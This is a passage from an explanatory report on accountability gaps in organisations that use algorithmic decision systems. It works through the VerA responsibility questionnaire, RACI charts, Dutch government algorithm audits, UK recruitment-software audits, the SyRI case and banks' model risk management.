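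As at the recruitment agency, the person who evaluates the software may be judging their own project. If that person is one of the letting agency's two owners, the staff who could contradict her are her employees. Large companies can have similar problems. After Rite Aid's pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". But a large company can at least give the review to another department.

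Baguley and colleagues at the University of Nottingham built their tool for firms like this. It is a Microsoft Forms questionnaire for organisations considering automated decisions. Its plain-language questions cover matters such as whether the firm will process personal data. Each answer determines the next question, giving 81 routes and 14 endpoints. At the end, the user receives a summary of what European data-protection law requires, what would be good practice, and what to record, including who authorised the project and how the firm will review it later.

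No more than five people tested the tool, each on a product they wanted to introduce. They liked it and mostly found it easy to use, but their main criticism was that it could not deal with nuance. The researchers suggest adding a human specialist, but recognise that small organisations may not have access to one. The test showed that people were willing to use the tool, but it did not show that their systems became safer. A questionnaire can prompt the letting agency to name a reviewer, but it relies on the agency's own answers and cannot reveal whether the vendor's software gives students lower scores.

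The reasons to expect small firms to leave these duties undone are much stronger than the evidence on how often they do. Only three of the 19 city employees worked for cities with fewer than 200,000 residents. The hospital survey offers a better comparison, because independent hospitals checked their models far less often than members of larger systems. However, even a small hospital has more staff and is more closely regulated than a letting agency.

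Small firms also have the advantage of short lines of command. If a rejected applicant complains to the letting agency, the owner may hear about it the same day, look at the file and switch the software off. At Rite Aid, by contrast, employees repeatedly marked the Bronx entry as a bad match, but nobody removed it. A small firm is also less likely to have several committees that each assume another is overseeing the system.

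In a small firm, a short line of command makes up for a lack of procedure, but not for a lack of expertise or independence. It helps most with errors that somebody notices. An owner can act quickly on an angry complaint, but students who never hear back about a flat will seldom know that software scored them, let alone complain. The person who can stop the system is also often the person who chose it.

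### What help would cost

An outside evaluator could supply both. Suppose one charges £4,000 to test the letting agency's software, which costs £6,000 a year. Few owners would pay two-thirds more to check software that appears to work. If 20 agencies use the same product and share the fee, each pays £200. But a shared test would look for faults common to all of them, and might miss a problem with student applicants that matters to only one. That agency would still have to check its own cases, perhaps by having the owner who did not choose the software read 50 rejected applications without seeing the scores, which would take a day or two and involve no fee.

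A company can fail to act on findings it has paid for. An earlier FTC order required Rite Aid to pay for independent assessments of its data security. The FTC alleges that one assessor had reported by January 2020 that the company did not consistently recheck its service providers, and that another reported the same problem two years later.

Sharing expertise is cheaper than buying it. The cities had the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments whose members exchange advice and documents. It publishes questions for vendors and a contract addendum that requires them to plan for and remedy incidents and to give the customer a way to monitor performance. A trade association could do the same for letting agencies. Joining another organisation's contract saves even more work, but the newcomer gets the terms the first customer accepted.

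Standard clauses are easy to copy, but the vendor has to accept them. Johnson and colleagues heard about many vendors that refused to amend their terms or answer basic questions, often citing intellectual property. One IT director asked how well a model performed, was told that this was "proprietary", and cancelled the purchase. She could cancel because her city's policy required an AI review before any purchase. Reviewers elsewhere could not stop purchases, which often went ahead. The owner of a small firm can refuse to buy without such a policy, but refusing helps less if every vendor offers the same terms.

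A small firm that can win only a few concessions should choose ones it can use without a specialist. The right to inspect a model is of little use to the letting agency, because nobody there could interpret what they saw. Notice of changes and the freedom to leave without a penalty are more useful, because the agency could act on them itself. A complete export of inputs and scores is also more useful, since the agency could give it to an evaluator if it ever had reason to pay for one.

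## Mapping tasks, responsibility and authority to find gaps

A small firm can look for gaps before it bargains with a vendor or pays an evaluator. It needs to list who does each task, who answers for each kind of problem and who has the power to fix it, and then compare the lists. VerA is an online questionnaire that makes this comparison. Angelika Adensamer, a legal expert, and Lukas Daniel Klausner, a researcher at the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences, developed it with funding from the Vienna Chamber of Labour. The name combines the German words *Verantwortung* (responsibility) and *Algorithmen* (algorithms), according to St. Pölten UAS's *Responsible Use of Algorithms*.

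Adensamer and Klausner also wrote guidelines for employers and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a firm. According to Adensamer and colleagues, the guidelines explain how to record who held each responsibility before the system was introduced and who will hold it afterwards. The earlier record matters because responsibilities can shift without anyone deciding that they should. For example, recruiters who match candidates to vacancies themselves can quickly correct a bad habit, but once software does the matching, they need the vendor's help to change how it is done. The guidelines also cover complaint channels, the basics of data-protection law and what staff need from the software, such as documentation. They end with a list of questions for the firm to answer.

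### What the user fills in

VerA has five blocks of questions.

- People: the user lists every person and group involved with the system. These names, plus "nobody", are the possible answers to the questions that follow.
- Tasks: the user names the holder of each of the seven tasks, from the decision to introduce the system to its evaluation.
- Problems: the user names who must deal with the matter, and bear the consequences, if the system misses its targets, fits badly into the organisation's procedures, prompts a data-protection complaint, suffers a security breach or is used wrongly.
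- Powers: the user names who can stop the system, change how it fits into procedures and daily use, correct the data, and order security measures.
- Channels: the user records whether these people and groups have ways to communicate and to complain internally.

"Nobody" is the default answer, which is a sensible choice. A user who skips a question gets a warning, not false reassurance.

Some of the wording is ambiguous. The questions about problems combine fixing a problem with bearing its consequences, although these often fall to different people. If an IT employee repairs a security breach and an owner has to answer for it, either name is correct. The on-screen instruction for the tasks is to name whoever has decision-making power in each area. For everyday use of the software, one person might name the recruiters who work with it and another might name their manager.

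The list of powers also leaves out changing the software. In Arkansas, where the vendor had miscoded cerebral palsy, the department could stop the program or change its own procedures, but it depended on the vendor to correct the code. An organisation that buys its software should add a fifth power, the power to make the vendor change it, and record who holds that power and how quickly they can get a change made.

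### Six checks on the answers

VerA compares the answers and lists possible problems under six headings. Adensamer and colleagues describe the checks in words, and the notation below is not theirs. T(*t*) is the set of people who hold task *t*. For a problem *p*, A(*p*) is the set of people who answer for it, M(*p*) the set who hold the matching task, and P(*p*) the set who hold the matching power. For a security breach, the matching task is security and the matching power is the authority to order security measures.

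| Gap | Test |
|---|---|
| Unassigned task | T(*t*) is empty for some task *t*. |
| Evaluator with another task | T(evaluation) shares a member with T(*t*) for some other task *t*. |
| Answerable without the task | Someone in A(*p*) is not in M(*p*). |
| Problem nobody answers for | A(*p*) is empty for some problem *p*. |
| Answerable without the power | Someone in A(*p*) is not in P(*p*). |
| Missing channel | Two people or groups who need to communicate have no channel between them. |

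Five of the tests are mechanical. The test for a missing channel also needs a judgement about who has to communicate with whom, because seven people and groups form 21 pairs, most of which do not need a formal channel.

Power and channels need separate checks, as a case from Arbeiterkammer Vorarlberg's *Technikfolgenabschätzung aus Arbeitnehmer:innenperspektive* (2022), the proceedings of a conference where Klausner presented this work, shows. The head of a company that sells tracking systems described devices worn round the neck, which the company had developed for safety in dangerous workplaces such as oil rigs and mines. A customer used them to record working hours on building sites, and the company's management found out only because a sales employee reported it. Even when a vendor learns of such misuse, it can usually do little about it without breaking its contract. A better channel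 would have brought the news sooner, but the company would still have had little power to act on it.

### The recruitment agency's first answers

The invented recruitment agency in the German paper is called Gutes Beispiel ("good example"). The two owners who run the project are Azra Jašarević, the computer scientist, and Deniz Nacar. TechSolve GmbH is the vendor. Two employees, Patrick Felderer and Eunice Oumarou, will try out the software. The agency sets up a working group on algorithms, which gathers what it knows and enters it into VerA.

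| Task | Holder |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to introduce or keep the system | Jašarević, Nacar |
| Development | TechSolve |
| Implementation | Nobody yet |
| Everyday use | Felderer, Oumarou |
| Security | Jašarević, IT department |
| Data management | Jašarević |
| Evaluation | Jašarević, Nacar |

The published example covers two of the five kinds of problem. Jašarević and Nacar both answer for missed targets, and nobody answers for data-protection complaints.

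T(implementation) is empty, so the agency has not assigned this task to anyone. A(data-protection complaints) is also empty. Jašarević manages the data, so a colleague might assume that complaints go to her, but the agency has only given her the job of looking after records, not replying to candidates who complain.

Evaluation has assigned holders, but Jašarević fails the independence check because she belongs to T(evaluation), T(data management) and T(security). If the agency treated this as a missing evaluator and only added a third person, Jašarević would still be judging her own work.

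The remaining finding is that A(missed targets) has two members. None of the six tests in the table covers this, but VerA's output includes a warning about overlapping responsibility as well as the problems that nobody answers for. The extra test is whether A(*p*) has more than one member.

Screenshots in the English paper by Adensamer and colleagues suggest that VerA applies the independence check narrowly. They list the overlap of evaluation with data management and with security, but not with the decision to introduce the system, although they name Jašarević and Nacar as the people who make that decision. Nacar therefore also fails the test as written in the table. The obvious response to the printed output is to drop Jašarević and let Nacar evaluate alone. That would remove the warnings about data and security, but leave the evaluation to someone who chose the software and answers for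 its targets.

### Reassigning the duties

Suppose the agency makes four changes. Nacar takes on implementation and the data-protection complaints, and becomes the only person who answers for missed targets. A third owner, who has had no part in the project, takes over the evaluation. The other tasks stay with their current owners.

The published example doesn't contain enough answers for the checks on problems and powers, so the answers below are made up. The table pairs problems with tasks and powers in one reasonable way, which may not exactly match VerA's.

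| Problem | Who answers | Who holds the matching task | Who holds the matching power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | Nacar | Deciding: Jašarević, Nacar | Stopping the system: Jašarević, Nacar |
| Poor fit with procedures | Nacar | Implementation: Nacar | Changing procedures and use: Nacar |
| Data-protection complaint | Nacar | Data management: Jašarević | Correcting data: Jašarević |
| Security breach | Jašarević | Security: Jašarević, IT department | Ordering security measures: Jašarević |
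| Wrong use | Nacar | Everyday use: Felderer, Oumarou | Changing procedures and use: Nacar |

The new arrangement resolves all four original findings. Every task has a holder, the evaluator holds no other task, and exactly one person answers for each problem. But it also produces three new warnings. Nacar answers for data-protection complaints without having the power to correct them or managing the data, and for wrong use without using the software.

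Nacar's lack of power to correct files is a gap. If a candidate complains that her file shows the wrong qualification, Nacar can apologise but cannot change the entry. The agency can fix this by giving Nacar a login.

The other two warnings are less clearly problems. Managers normally answer for how employees use a program without using it themselves. Moving that duty to Felderer and Oumarou would remove the warning but create worse ones, because they would share the duty and neither could change the procedures. If complaints went to Jašarević, who manages the data and can correct it, all the checks would pass, but she would be deciding complaints about her own records. VerA's independence check would miss this because it covers only evaluation.

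The checks can therefore conflict. One favours giving a problem to the person who does the related work, but sometimes it makes more sense to give it to someone else. The agency could reasonably leave both warnings in place and write down why. The easiest way to remove them would be to enter Nacar as a second holder of data management and of everyday use, but that would change nothing in the office.

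Finally, the third owner needs a way to hear from Felderer and Oumarou about bad matches and to question TechSolve. If TechSolve speaks only to Jašarević, the third owner will get every technical answer from one of the people they are evaluating. A monthly meeting with the two employees and a named contact at TechSolve would solve this.

Nacar now answers for four of the five kinds of problem, and none of the checks measures how much one person has to handle. The agency may have replaced several small gaps with one large one, which occurs whenever Nacar is ill or busy.

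### Comparison with a RACI chart

Many firms already use a simpler kind of map, the RACI chart, which is common in project management. Each row is a task and each column a person or group. R marks whoever is responsible for doing the work, and A marks whoever is accountable for it. C marks people to consult beforehand, and I marks people to inform. By convention, each row has exactly one A and at least one R.

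Four rows of a chart for the agency's original plan might look like this.

| Task | Jašarević | Nacar | TechSolve | Felderer and Oumarou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | C | A | R | C |
| Implementation | – | – | – | – |
| Data management | A, R | I | C | I |
| Evaluation | A, R | R | I | C |

The chart clearly shows that the implementation row is empty. It handles shared duties well, because the rule of one A per row would have made the two owners settle who answers for what. It also separates doing the work from answering for it, which VerA's questions about problems do not.

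The evaluation row looks correct because it is complete and follows the rules. A reader will notice the conflict of interest only by comparing it with the data management row and knowing that one person should not hold both. A RACI chart also has no letter for power, so if the agency made Nacar accountable for data-protection complaints, the chart would look the same whether or not Nacar had a login. If the chart has rows only for the seven tasks, it leaves out complaints altogether.

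The C and I entries in a chart show who should hear about a task, while VerA's questions cover whether a communication channel exists. A chart can list the two employees as people to consult about the evaluation even if nobody has arranged to consult them.

A firm that already has a RACI chart can get much of VerA's benefit by adding a column headed "can change or stop it", adding a row for each of the five kinds of problem, and checking whether the evaluator has an R or an A anywhere else. Neither method records to whom each accountable person answers (the forum, in Bovens's terms), so the firm should write that down too. Jašarević, for example, can be given an A without the chart showing whether the other owners will ever ask her for the figures.

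### What the questionnaire cannot find

VerA's output includes a notice that the list is meant to prompt closer thought and may be incomplete. Adensamer and colleagues point out, for example, that the list does not show how the agency's working group fits into the firm's own structure of responsibility. The agency set up the group for this one project, and it is unclear whether the group can give anyone instructions, whom it reports to and whether it will still exist after the pilot.

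A box can be filled with a group's name instead of a person's. The screenshots appear to show the working group entered under implementation, although the output lists the task as still open. If the agency entered only the group, the check for unassigned tasks should pass, and each member could keep assuming that another member was writing the procedures. A firm can guard against this by requiring a person's name in every box and allowing a group only as a second entry.

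Training is a larger omission, because none of the five blocks covers what people know or how much time they have. Felderer and Oumarou could pass every check even if nobody had ever explained a bad match to them. Yet Adensamer and colleagues treat the ability to understand and question a system's decisions as a precondition for holding anyone responsible.

Such a questionnaire also records what people say about their work rather than what they do. A Rite Aid manager could have truthfully named the department in charge of training, although the FTC alleges that the company almost never checked that the training had happened. The form might still have exposed the lack of accuracy tests, because an honest manager would have had to answer that nobody did them.

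An easy way to test the answers is to have several people fill in the form separately. Suppose Jašarević names Nacar for implementation, Nacar names TechSolve, and TechSolve's project manager names the agency's IT department. Every form assigns the task, but comparing them shows that nobody has accepted it. Gutes Beispiel's working group produces one agreed set of answers, so it might never notice such a disagreement. A works council could also complete its own copy and compare it with management's.

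People can only map the systems they know about. *Algorithmisches Management* (Fülöp, 2025), a paper for the Vienna Chamber of Labour about software that takes over management functions, notes that employers and employees often cannot reliably recognise problematic systems. A map also goes out of date. The Vorarlberg conference report warns that a company with headquarters abroad may update a system without the local works council noticing. An update that adds a new source of candidate data, for instance, would give Jašarević more to look after without changing any name on the form. The agency should therefore repeat the exercise after each major update and whenever someone on the form leaves.

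### Very small and very flat organisations

Adensamer and colleagues doubt that their method suits very small or very flat organisations. It assumes, for example, that the people who develop a system are not the people who use it every day. The researchers think such organisations could still use the method as a starting point for discussion.

The form's checks are of little help to some small organisations. If two business partners both use the software, whichever of them evaluates it is also a user, so the independence check fails however they divide the other tasks. The warning is correct, but it doesn't help them choose between arrangements, because only bringing in a third person would remove it. In a cooperative where all eight members answer for everything, the form would produce an overlap warning for each of the five problems, including those the members handle well together.

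The exercise is still of some use in both cases. The two partners could find that only one of them can correct the data, or that neither has the password to switch the system off. The questions about powers are probably more useful to them than the questions about tasks, because two people who share an office usually know what the other is doing but may never have tried to stop the software.

### Whether anyone has tested it

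Adensamer and colleagues planned to try the guidelines and VerA in case studies, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this. Instead, they consulted experts in fields including business studies, organisation theory, sociology and human-computer interaction. They also spoke to representatives of both sides of Austrian industrial relations, the Chamber of Labour and the Federation of Austrian Industries. These informal conversations focused on whether the guidelines were practical and the tool usable.

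This was a reasonable substitute for part of the work. People who deal with many industries can tell whether a question makes sense to employers, and having both sides comment reduces the risk that the form favours one of them. But the Chamber also helped develop the tool and paid for the project, so VerA's own independence check would have flagged its role as an evaluator. Experts also can't tell from reviewing the form whether a busy owner will fill it in honestly or act on the warnings.

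Researchers could test VerA properly without much difficulty. They could ask twenty firms to use it and give another twenty only the list of seven tasks, then count, after six months, the duties that someone was actually carrying out. The comparison with a bare list matters because much of the benefit may come from discussing the subject at all. The researchers would have to check test results, complaint files and login permissions, since a second questionnaire would share the weaknesses of the first.

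St. Pölten UAS announced that the researchers would use feedback from companies to develop the tool and the guidelines further. Nobody seems to have published the results of that feedback, or any trial of VerA in a working organisation. The case for the method therefore rests on its logic and on a made-up agency whose gaps the researchers designed. That is enough to recommend it as an inexpensive first step, but not to claim that firms using it have fewer gaps a year later.

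It is also unclear whether VerA is still available. In 2021, Adensamer and colleagues gave an address for it on the Chamber of Labour's website. Fülöp's paper of November 2025 does not mention VerA, although the Chamber had funded the tool and the paper ends with a list of further resources. This is only weak evidence that the Chamber has dropped it, because the paper argues for a new European directive and lists resources that serve that argument. A firm that cannot open VerA can still answer the same questions on paper and compare the names by hand.

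## What questionnaires and audits have found

The only published results from VerA concern a fictional agency, but researchers, auditors, regulators and courts have looked for similar gaps in real organisations. Their findings depended heavily on what they could see.

### A financial institution with no benchmark

For *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability*, Kanellopoulos (2018) gave a large financial institution a questionnaire about software that sorted its web and mobile users by digital literacy. The institution wanted to offer advanced functions to people who were good with technology and basic ones to everyone else.

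Half of the questionnaire is technical. It covers whether the organisation discloses that it uses an algorithm, where the data come from, how the model works, how the developers measure its performance, and whether they can trace an error to its cause. The other half covers the organisation itself, including who is responsible if the algorithm harms users and who has the authority to change it. The organisation does not have to hand over any data, which makes it easier to agree to take part, but the assessor has to rely on what the organisation's own experts say.

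The institution fully controlled the selection and quality of its data. Its developers had chosen fairly simple methods, partly because these are easier to explain than a neural network. One was clustering, which groups similar customers but leaves people to interpret the groups. Suppose customers in one group log in twice a month and leave within a minute. They may be confused, or they may know exactly where to find their balance. The institution could not tell, because nobody had labelled any customers as digitally literate or not, so it had no benchmark for judging whether the software sorted people correctly. Kanellopoulos suggests that an expert inside the institution could have labelled a few examples for the software to learn from.

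The organisation also seemed to have no formal process for dealing with users whom the algorithm harmed or frustrated, and nobody was responsible for making sure that the algorithm worked as planned. Having nobody in that role may help to explain why there was no benchmark, since anyone with that job would have had to ask early on how to recognise a correct result.

This is a single case, which Kanellopoulos reports in a few paragraphs. As head of Code4Thought, a firm that sells such assessments, Kanellopoulos had an interest in finding the questions useful. Kanellopoulos reports that they were useful because they challenged the developers to defend their choices, but doesn't say whether the institution later appointed anyone. The stakes were also low, since a customer put in the wrong group would see a simpler menu. The institution may well take more care over software that decides on loans.

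### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks whether the government carries out its policies properly, could ask for far more than answers to a questionnaire. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it examined one algorithm at each of nine organisations. Four of the algorithms could approve applications, for example for housing benefit or a state pension, with no official involved. An official reviewed any application that did not meet all the conditions.

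The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors had written one in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), lists the questions under governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles running through all four. Several of them concern accountability gaps directly:

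- Has the organisation described everyone's roles, responsibilities and powers, including who owns the algorithm, and does it apply this description in practice?
- Has it recorded its agreements with any outside parties that do part of the work?
- Does it monitor the algorithm periodically?
- Does anyone maintain the algorithm once it is in use?

The last question is about the risk that an organisation puts all its effort into building and launching an algorithm and never hands it over to the people who have to look after it.

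VerA accepts whatever name the user enters, whereas the auditors required each organisation to explain how it limited each risk and to supply supporting documents. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and judged whether the remaining risk was low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. The organisations could respond before the auditors settled their ratings. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on one or more of the important points, so a failure does not mean that the algorithm was making bad decisions.

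| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
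| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several points |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points |
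| National Office for Identity Data | Helps assess the quality of photographs for identity documents | Failed on several points |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed.

The Directorate-General for Migration and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing on who was responsible for what. The identity office's contract contained no clear terms about the algorithm, and the office did not know which features of a photograph the algorithm used. The office therefore could not check whether the software still did its job or whether it rejected photographs of some groups more often than others, although the auditors did not find that it discriminated.

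An organisation did not fail the audit just because it relied on an outside party. The collection agency depends on the national vehicle registry for the data it uses to address fines, but the two had a written agreement on service quality, and someone regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions.

Most of the nine organisations had given their algorithm a clear purpose, but they paid less attention to checking periodically that it still served that purpose. Where an organisation processed large numbers of cases, staff often took the absence of error messages as proof that the algorithm was working correctly, even though a program can reject the wrong person without producing an error message. The Enterprise Agency used its experience of earlier applications to improve later versions of its model, but it had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for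 and what they received, so it could not say whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications.

Six of the nine organisations did not know who had permission to change the algorithm, or whether access to it and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. People with no responsibility for the algorithm may therefore have been able to change it or see its data. This differs from most of the cases described so far, in which the responsible person had too little authority.

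### What changed after the audit

The State Secretary for Digitisation asked the departments to have their chief information officers and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. She concluded from their assessments that the risks were under control for the time being. This was closer to a self-assessment than a second audit, because the officers belonged to the administration whose systems had failed. It was still a reasonable stopgap, since switching off an algorithm can also do harm. The auditors point out that staff then have to do more work by hand and receive fewer warnings of misuse.

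The identity office replied, in documents published by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), that it had already dealt with the finding about its vendor. Its change procedure now stated that the vendor could not alter the algorithm in a new version without the office's knowledge. The rule lets the office know when to test the software but does not specify how. The office could, for example, keep a few hundred acceptable photographs of people of different ages and skin colours, run them through each new version and count the rejections, which would not require access to the vendor's code.

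The office also said it had received no complaints about the algorithm from citizens or from the bodies that issue documents. This is weak evidence, because someone whose photograph is rejected will probably just have another taken.

Several organisations rejected some or all of the conclusions. The auditors called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying, and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to address the risks. The auditors could publish their findings and recommend changes, but could not require the changes themselves.

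In 2026 the auditors reported on another police system, iTrechter, which uses profiles. Their answers to MPs appear in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The police had not carried out a data-protection impact assessment, a study of a system's privacy risks. The auditors had found the same omission for the crime-prediction system in 2022. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, and for about half of the profiles examined they had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data used.

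The police gave every profile a clear purpose and had a public prosecutor review the reasons for using it, which provided a check from outside the force. The 2026 findings suggest that criticism of one system had not led the police to check all their systems routinely. They don't show that the police ignored the earlier audit, because the two systems are different.

### An inventory of Dutch government AI

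An audit of nine algorithms could not show how many others the government had. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they were using or had used. They listed 433 systems, of which 167 were still experiments and 141 had been abandoned.

For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations. In some cases they had never set a goal, and in others they had set one but did not know whether the system had met it. For more than half of their systems, they had also not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

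Only 5% of the 433 systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. That figure may understate the register's coverage, because the total includes experiments and abandoned systems. A year later, in August 2025, the cabinet acknowledged that progress on registration was still insufficient and that this left high-risk uses without adequate oversight, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

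The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk and 30 as high risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer notes that they had a reason to choose low ratings, because the European Union's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. Some of the ratings were also provisional, which the totals do not show. Van Noordt (2024), in a presentation of the results, quotes one organisation that had sorted its systems roughly and said of the formal classification, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems."

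Respondents also decide what to leave out. On one completed form for an earlier survey, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Vragenlijst Zicht op Algoritmes*, the respondent wrote that several bodies, including the National Archives, used algorithms that had no effect on decisions about any particular case, citizen or business. The people running the algorithms made that judgement themselves, though it may well be true. The *Algorithm assessment report* from New Zealand's data.govt.nz relies on similar judgements. It summarises self-assessments by fourteen agencies and describes every algorithm in the review as part of a policy with clear public benefit, but an agency is unlikely to describe its own work in any other way.

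### Recruitment software in the UK

In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, published the results of audits of companies that build or supply AI tools for recruitment. The companies had agreed to take part.

Some of the vendors had wrongly called themselves processors under data-protection law, meaning that they acted only on a client's behalf, when they were controllers. A vendor that only ranks applicants on an employer's instructions may be a processor. If it also keeps the applicants' details to improve a product it sells to others, it is a controller for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose.

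When a vendor is wrongly classed as a data processor, there can be duties that neither the vendor nor the employer carries out. Suppose an applicant asks why a vendor still has her CV two years after she applied for a job. The vendor believes it is a processor, so it refers her to the employer, which doesn't know the vendor kept the CV and has no access to it. Both companies are following their contract, and their answers to a questionnaire would probably match it, so someone has to compare the contract with what actually happens to the data.

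The regulator made nearly 300 recommendations, and the vendors accepted all of them in full or in part. Accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee that a vendor will act on it. But because these vendors supply many employers, correcting one practice can benefit applicants to all of those employers.

### SyRI and the questions nobody asked in time

The audits in the Netherlands and the UK examined systems that organisations were already using or selling. The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, shows why it is better to ask questions earlier. SyRI combined government records, including those on work, tax, debts, housing and education, to list people to investigate for possible welfare fraud. Local authorities used it only in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods", which had high rates of poverty and crime and many people on benefits.

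The national data-protection authority and the Council of State both criticised the plan for SyRI before it became law in 2014. Both thought the government had not shown that such an intrusion was proportionate, and the authority also thought it had not shown that no milder method would do. But these two bodies could only advise. Both houses of parliament could have rejected the legislation, but they passed it without a debate. Politicians later conceded that they had paid too little attention. They seem to have regarded SyRI as a tool for administering an existing policy, not as a policy choice in itself.

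Opposition grew only after a coalition of civil society groups asked for documents about SyRI at the end of 2016. The government released some but withheld others, including audit reports, needed to judge whether the system was proportionate. The coalition sued in March 2018 and added two well-known writers as claimants, partly so that they could discuss the case on television.

By then SyRI was not performing well. Four municipalities had started five projects. In Eindhoven, the project team had so much trouble with the data that it largely bypassed the system for half of its investigation and did not use it at all for the other half. Capelle aan den IJssel reported that SyRI had revealed nothing the municipality did not already know from other methods, and it pursued none of the leads. The other three projects, two in Rotterdam and one in Haarlem, were cancelled.

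In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. The government did not appeal, but said it wanted to learn from the case and create a new system.

The ruling ended SyRI, but it could not replace the debate parliament could have held in 2014 about whether the state should search poor neighbourhoods in this way, whether the software would work, and how local authorities would use it. The court could decide only whether the legislation was compatible with human rights, and said that weighing the wider interests was not its job. The government therefore remained free to try again with better legislation, although nobody had settled whether the public wanted such a system.

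Evidence is also harder to get once a system is running. Before the SyRI law passed, the government needed parliament's approval, and parliament could have demanded a full explanation first. Afterwards, the government could argue that disclosure would reveal how it caught fraud, and the people challenging SyRI had to overcome that argument before they could examine anything. The court could not verify how the model worked. Its ruling came more than five years after the legislation and could not undo the searches already carried out.

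Late scrutiny still achieved a good deal. Rotterdam's mayor cancelled the city's second project in July 2019, well before the court ruling, after months of council debate and protests by residents. SyRI is also famous because it ended in court. Few people would have heard about a similar failure that an official elsewhere noticed a month after launch and quietly fixed.

### What each method can see

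| Method | What the inquirer sees | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What staff know and choose to report | Cheap enough to send to every organisation, and usable before a system is introduced | Faults and duties that nobody inside knows about |
| Audit | Documents, interviews and sometimes the model | Tests what people say against evidence | Habits that leave no record, and anything outside the auditor's criteria |
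| Lawsuit | Whatever the parties disclose or the court obtains | Can force an organisation to stop | Anything that does not bear on the legal claim |
| Journalism | Whatever reporters can obtain | Reporters choose their own questions | Systems that nobody suspects |

Self-reporting is better at showing that nobody is responsible for a system than at finding faults in it. The Dutch organisations could report that they did not know how well their AI performed, but only someone who had checked the software could report that a vendor had left diabetes out of a formula.

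Auditors can do that checking, within limits. The Dutch auditors saw the models in most cases and could explain in outline how they worked, but for the outsourced photograph software they faced the same obstacle as the office that used it. Auditors also look mainly for what their criteria cover. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires a bias audit, which an employer could pass without having anyone to answer complaints.

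Lawsuits can reveal more than any audit, but only if the case depends on how the software works. The Arkansas trial exposed an error in the care algorithm that the state had missed for months. The SyRI court was able to rule against the state without seeing the model, because the lack of transparency was itself a reason to do so. In both cases the system was already in use before anyone sued.

Journalists can sometimes get as much access to a system as an auditor. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the training data, model file and code of a system that Rotterdam used to score people's risk. The reporters could then study the system's design and whether it affected some groups more than others. Few newsrooms can spend two years on one system, and they have no power to make a city change it.

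An organisation or a government can combine these methods by sending everyone a short questionnaire, then auditing the places with alarming answers and a few with perfect ones. The perfect answers need checking because a manager who knows nothing about a system may see no problem to report.

### Why these findings give no overall rate

The Dutch audit found that two-thirds of the algorithms it examined failed basic requirements. The Algemene Rekenkamer warns against applying that figure to all government algorithms, because its auditors deliberately chose ones that affected people heavily and seemed most likely to be misused.

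Auditing only the algorithms that look risky can make the overall failure rate seem much higher than it is. Suppose a government has 1,000 algorithms, and 100 of them look risky. If 60 of the risky ones and 90 of the others would fail an audit, the overall failure rate is 15%. But auditors who pick nine from the risky group should expect five or six failures, a rate of about 60%. Even if the Dutch auditors had chosen their nine at random from a large pool, six failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

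Other ways of choosing cases can bias the result in the opposite direction. The British vendors agreed to be audited, which a company with something to hide is less likely to do. Kanellopoulos studied an institution willing to let an outsider ask questions. The Dutch inventory comes closest to giving a rate because it covered 70 organisations rather than a chosen few, but its 35% figure relies on organisations reporting that they did not know whether their systems worked. Some of the others may have wrongly believed that theirs did.

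These inquiries also covered large institutions, public bodies and specialist vendors. None examined firms as small as a letting agency with nine staff or a recruitment agency with four owners. The rate among such firms could be higher or lower. To find out, researchers would have to visit a random sample of small firms, including those that did not think they had an algorithm.

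## Assigning owners, independent checkers and records

An audit describes a system at one moment, and the people named in it may leave a month later. To keep duties assigned between audits, an organisation needs an owner for each system, a different person to check it, and records that remain after both have left. Banks have the most developed version of this arrangement, which they call model risk management.

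### How banks divide the work

Bank regulators define a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that an applicant will not repay a loan. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Usually called SR 11-7, it was the main American text on the subject for fifteen years.

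SR 11-7 separated three roles. A model's owner, usually in the business unit that used it, was ultimately accountable for its use and performance. Risk-control staff arranged for independent people to validate the model, and had the authority to restrict its use. Internal auditors checked that the owner and the control staff were doing their jobs. An auditor who had helped validate a model was not supposed to assess the framework as a whole, because they would be reviewing their own work.

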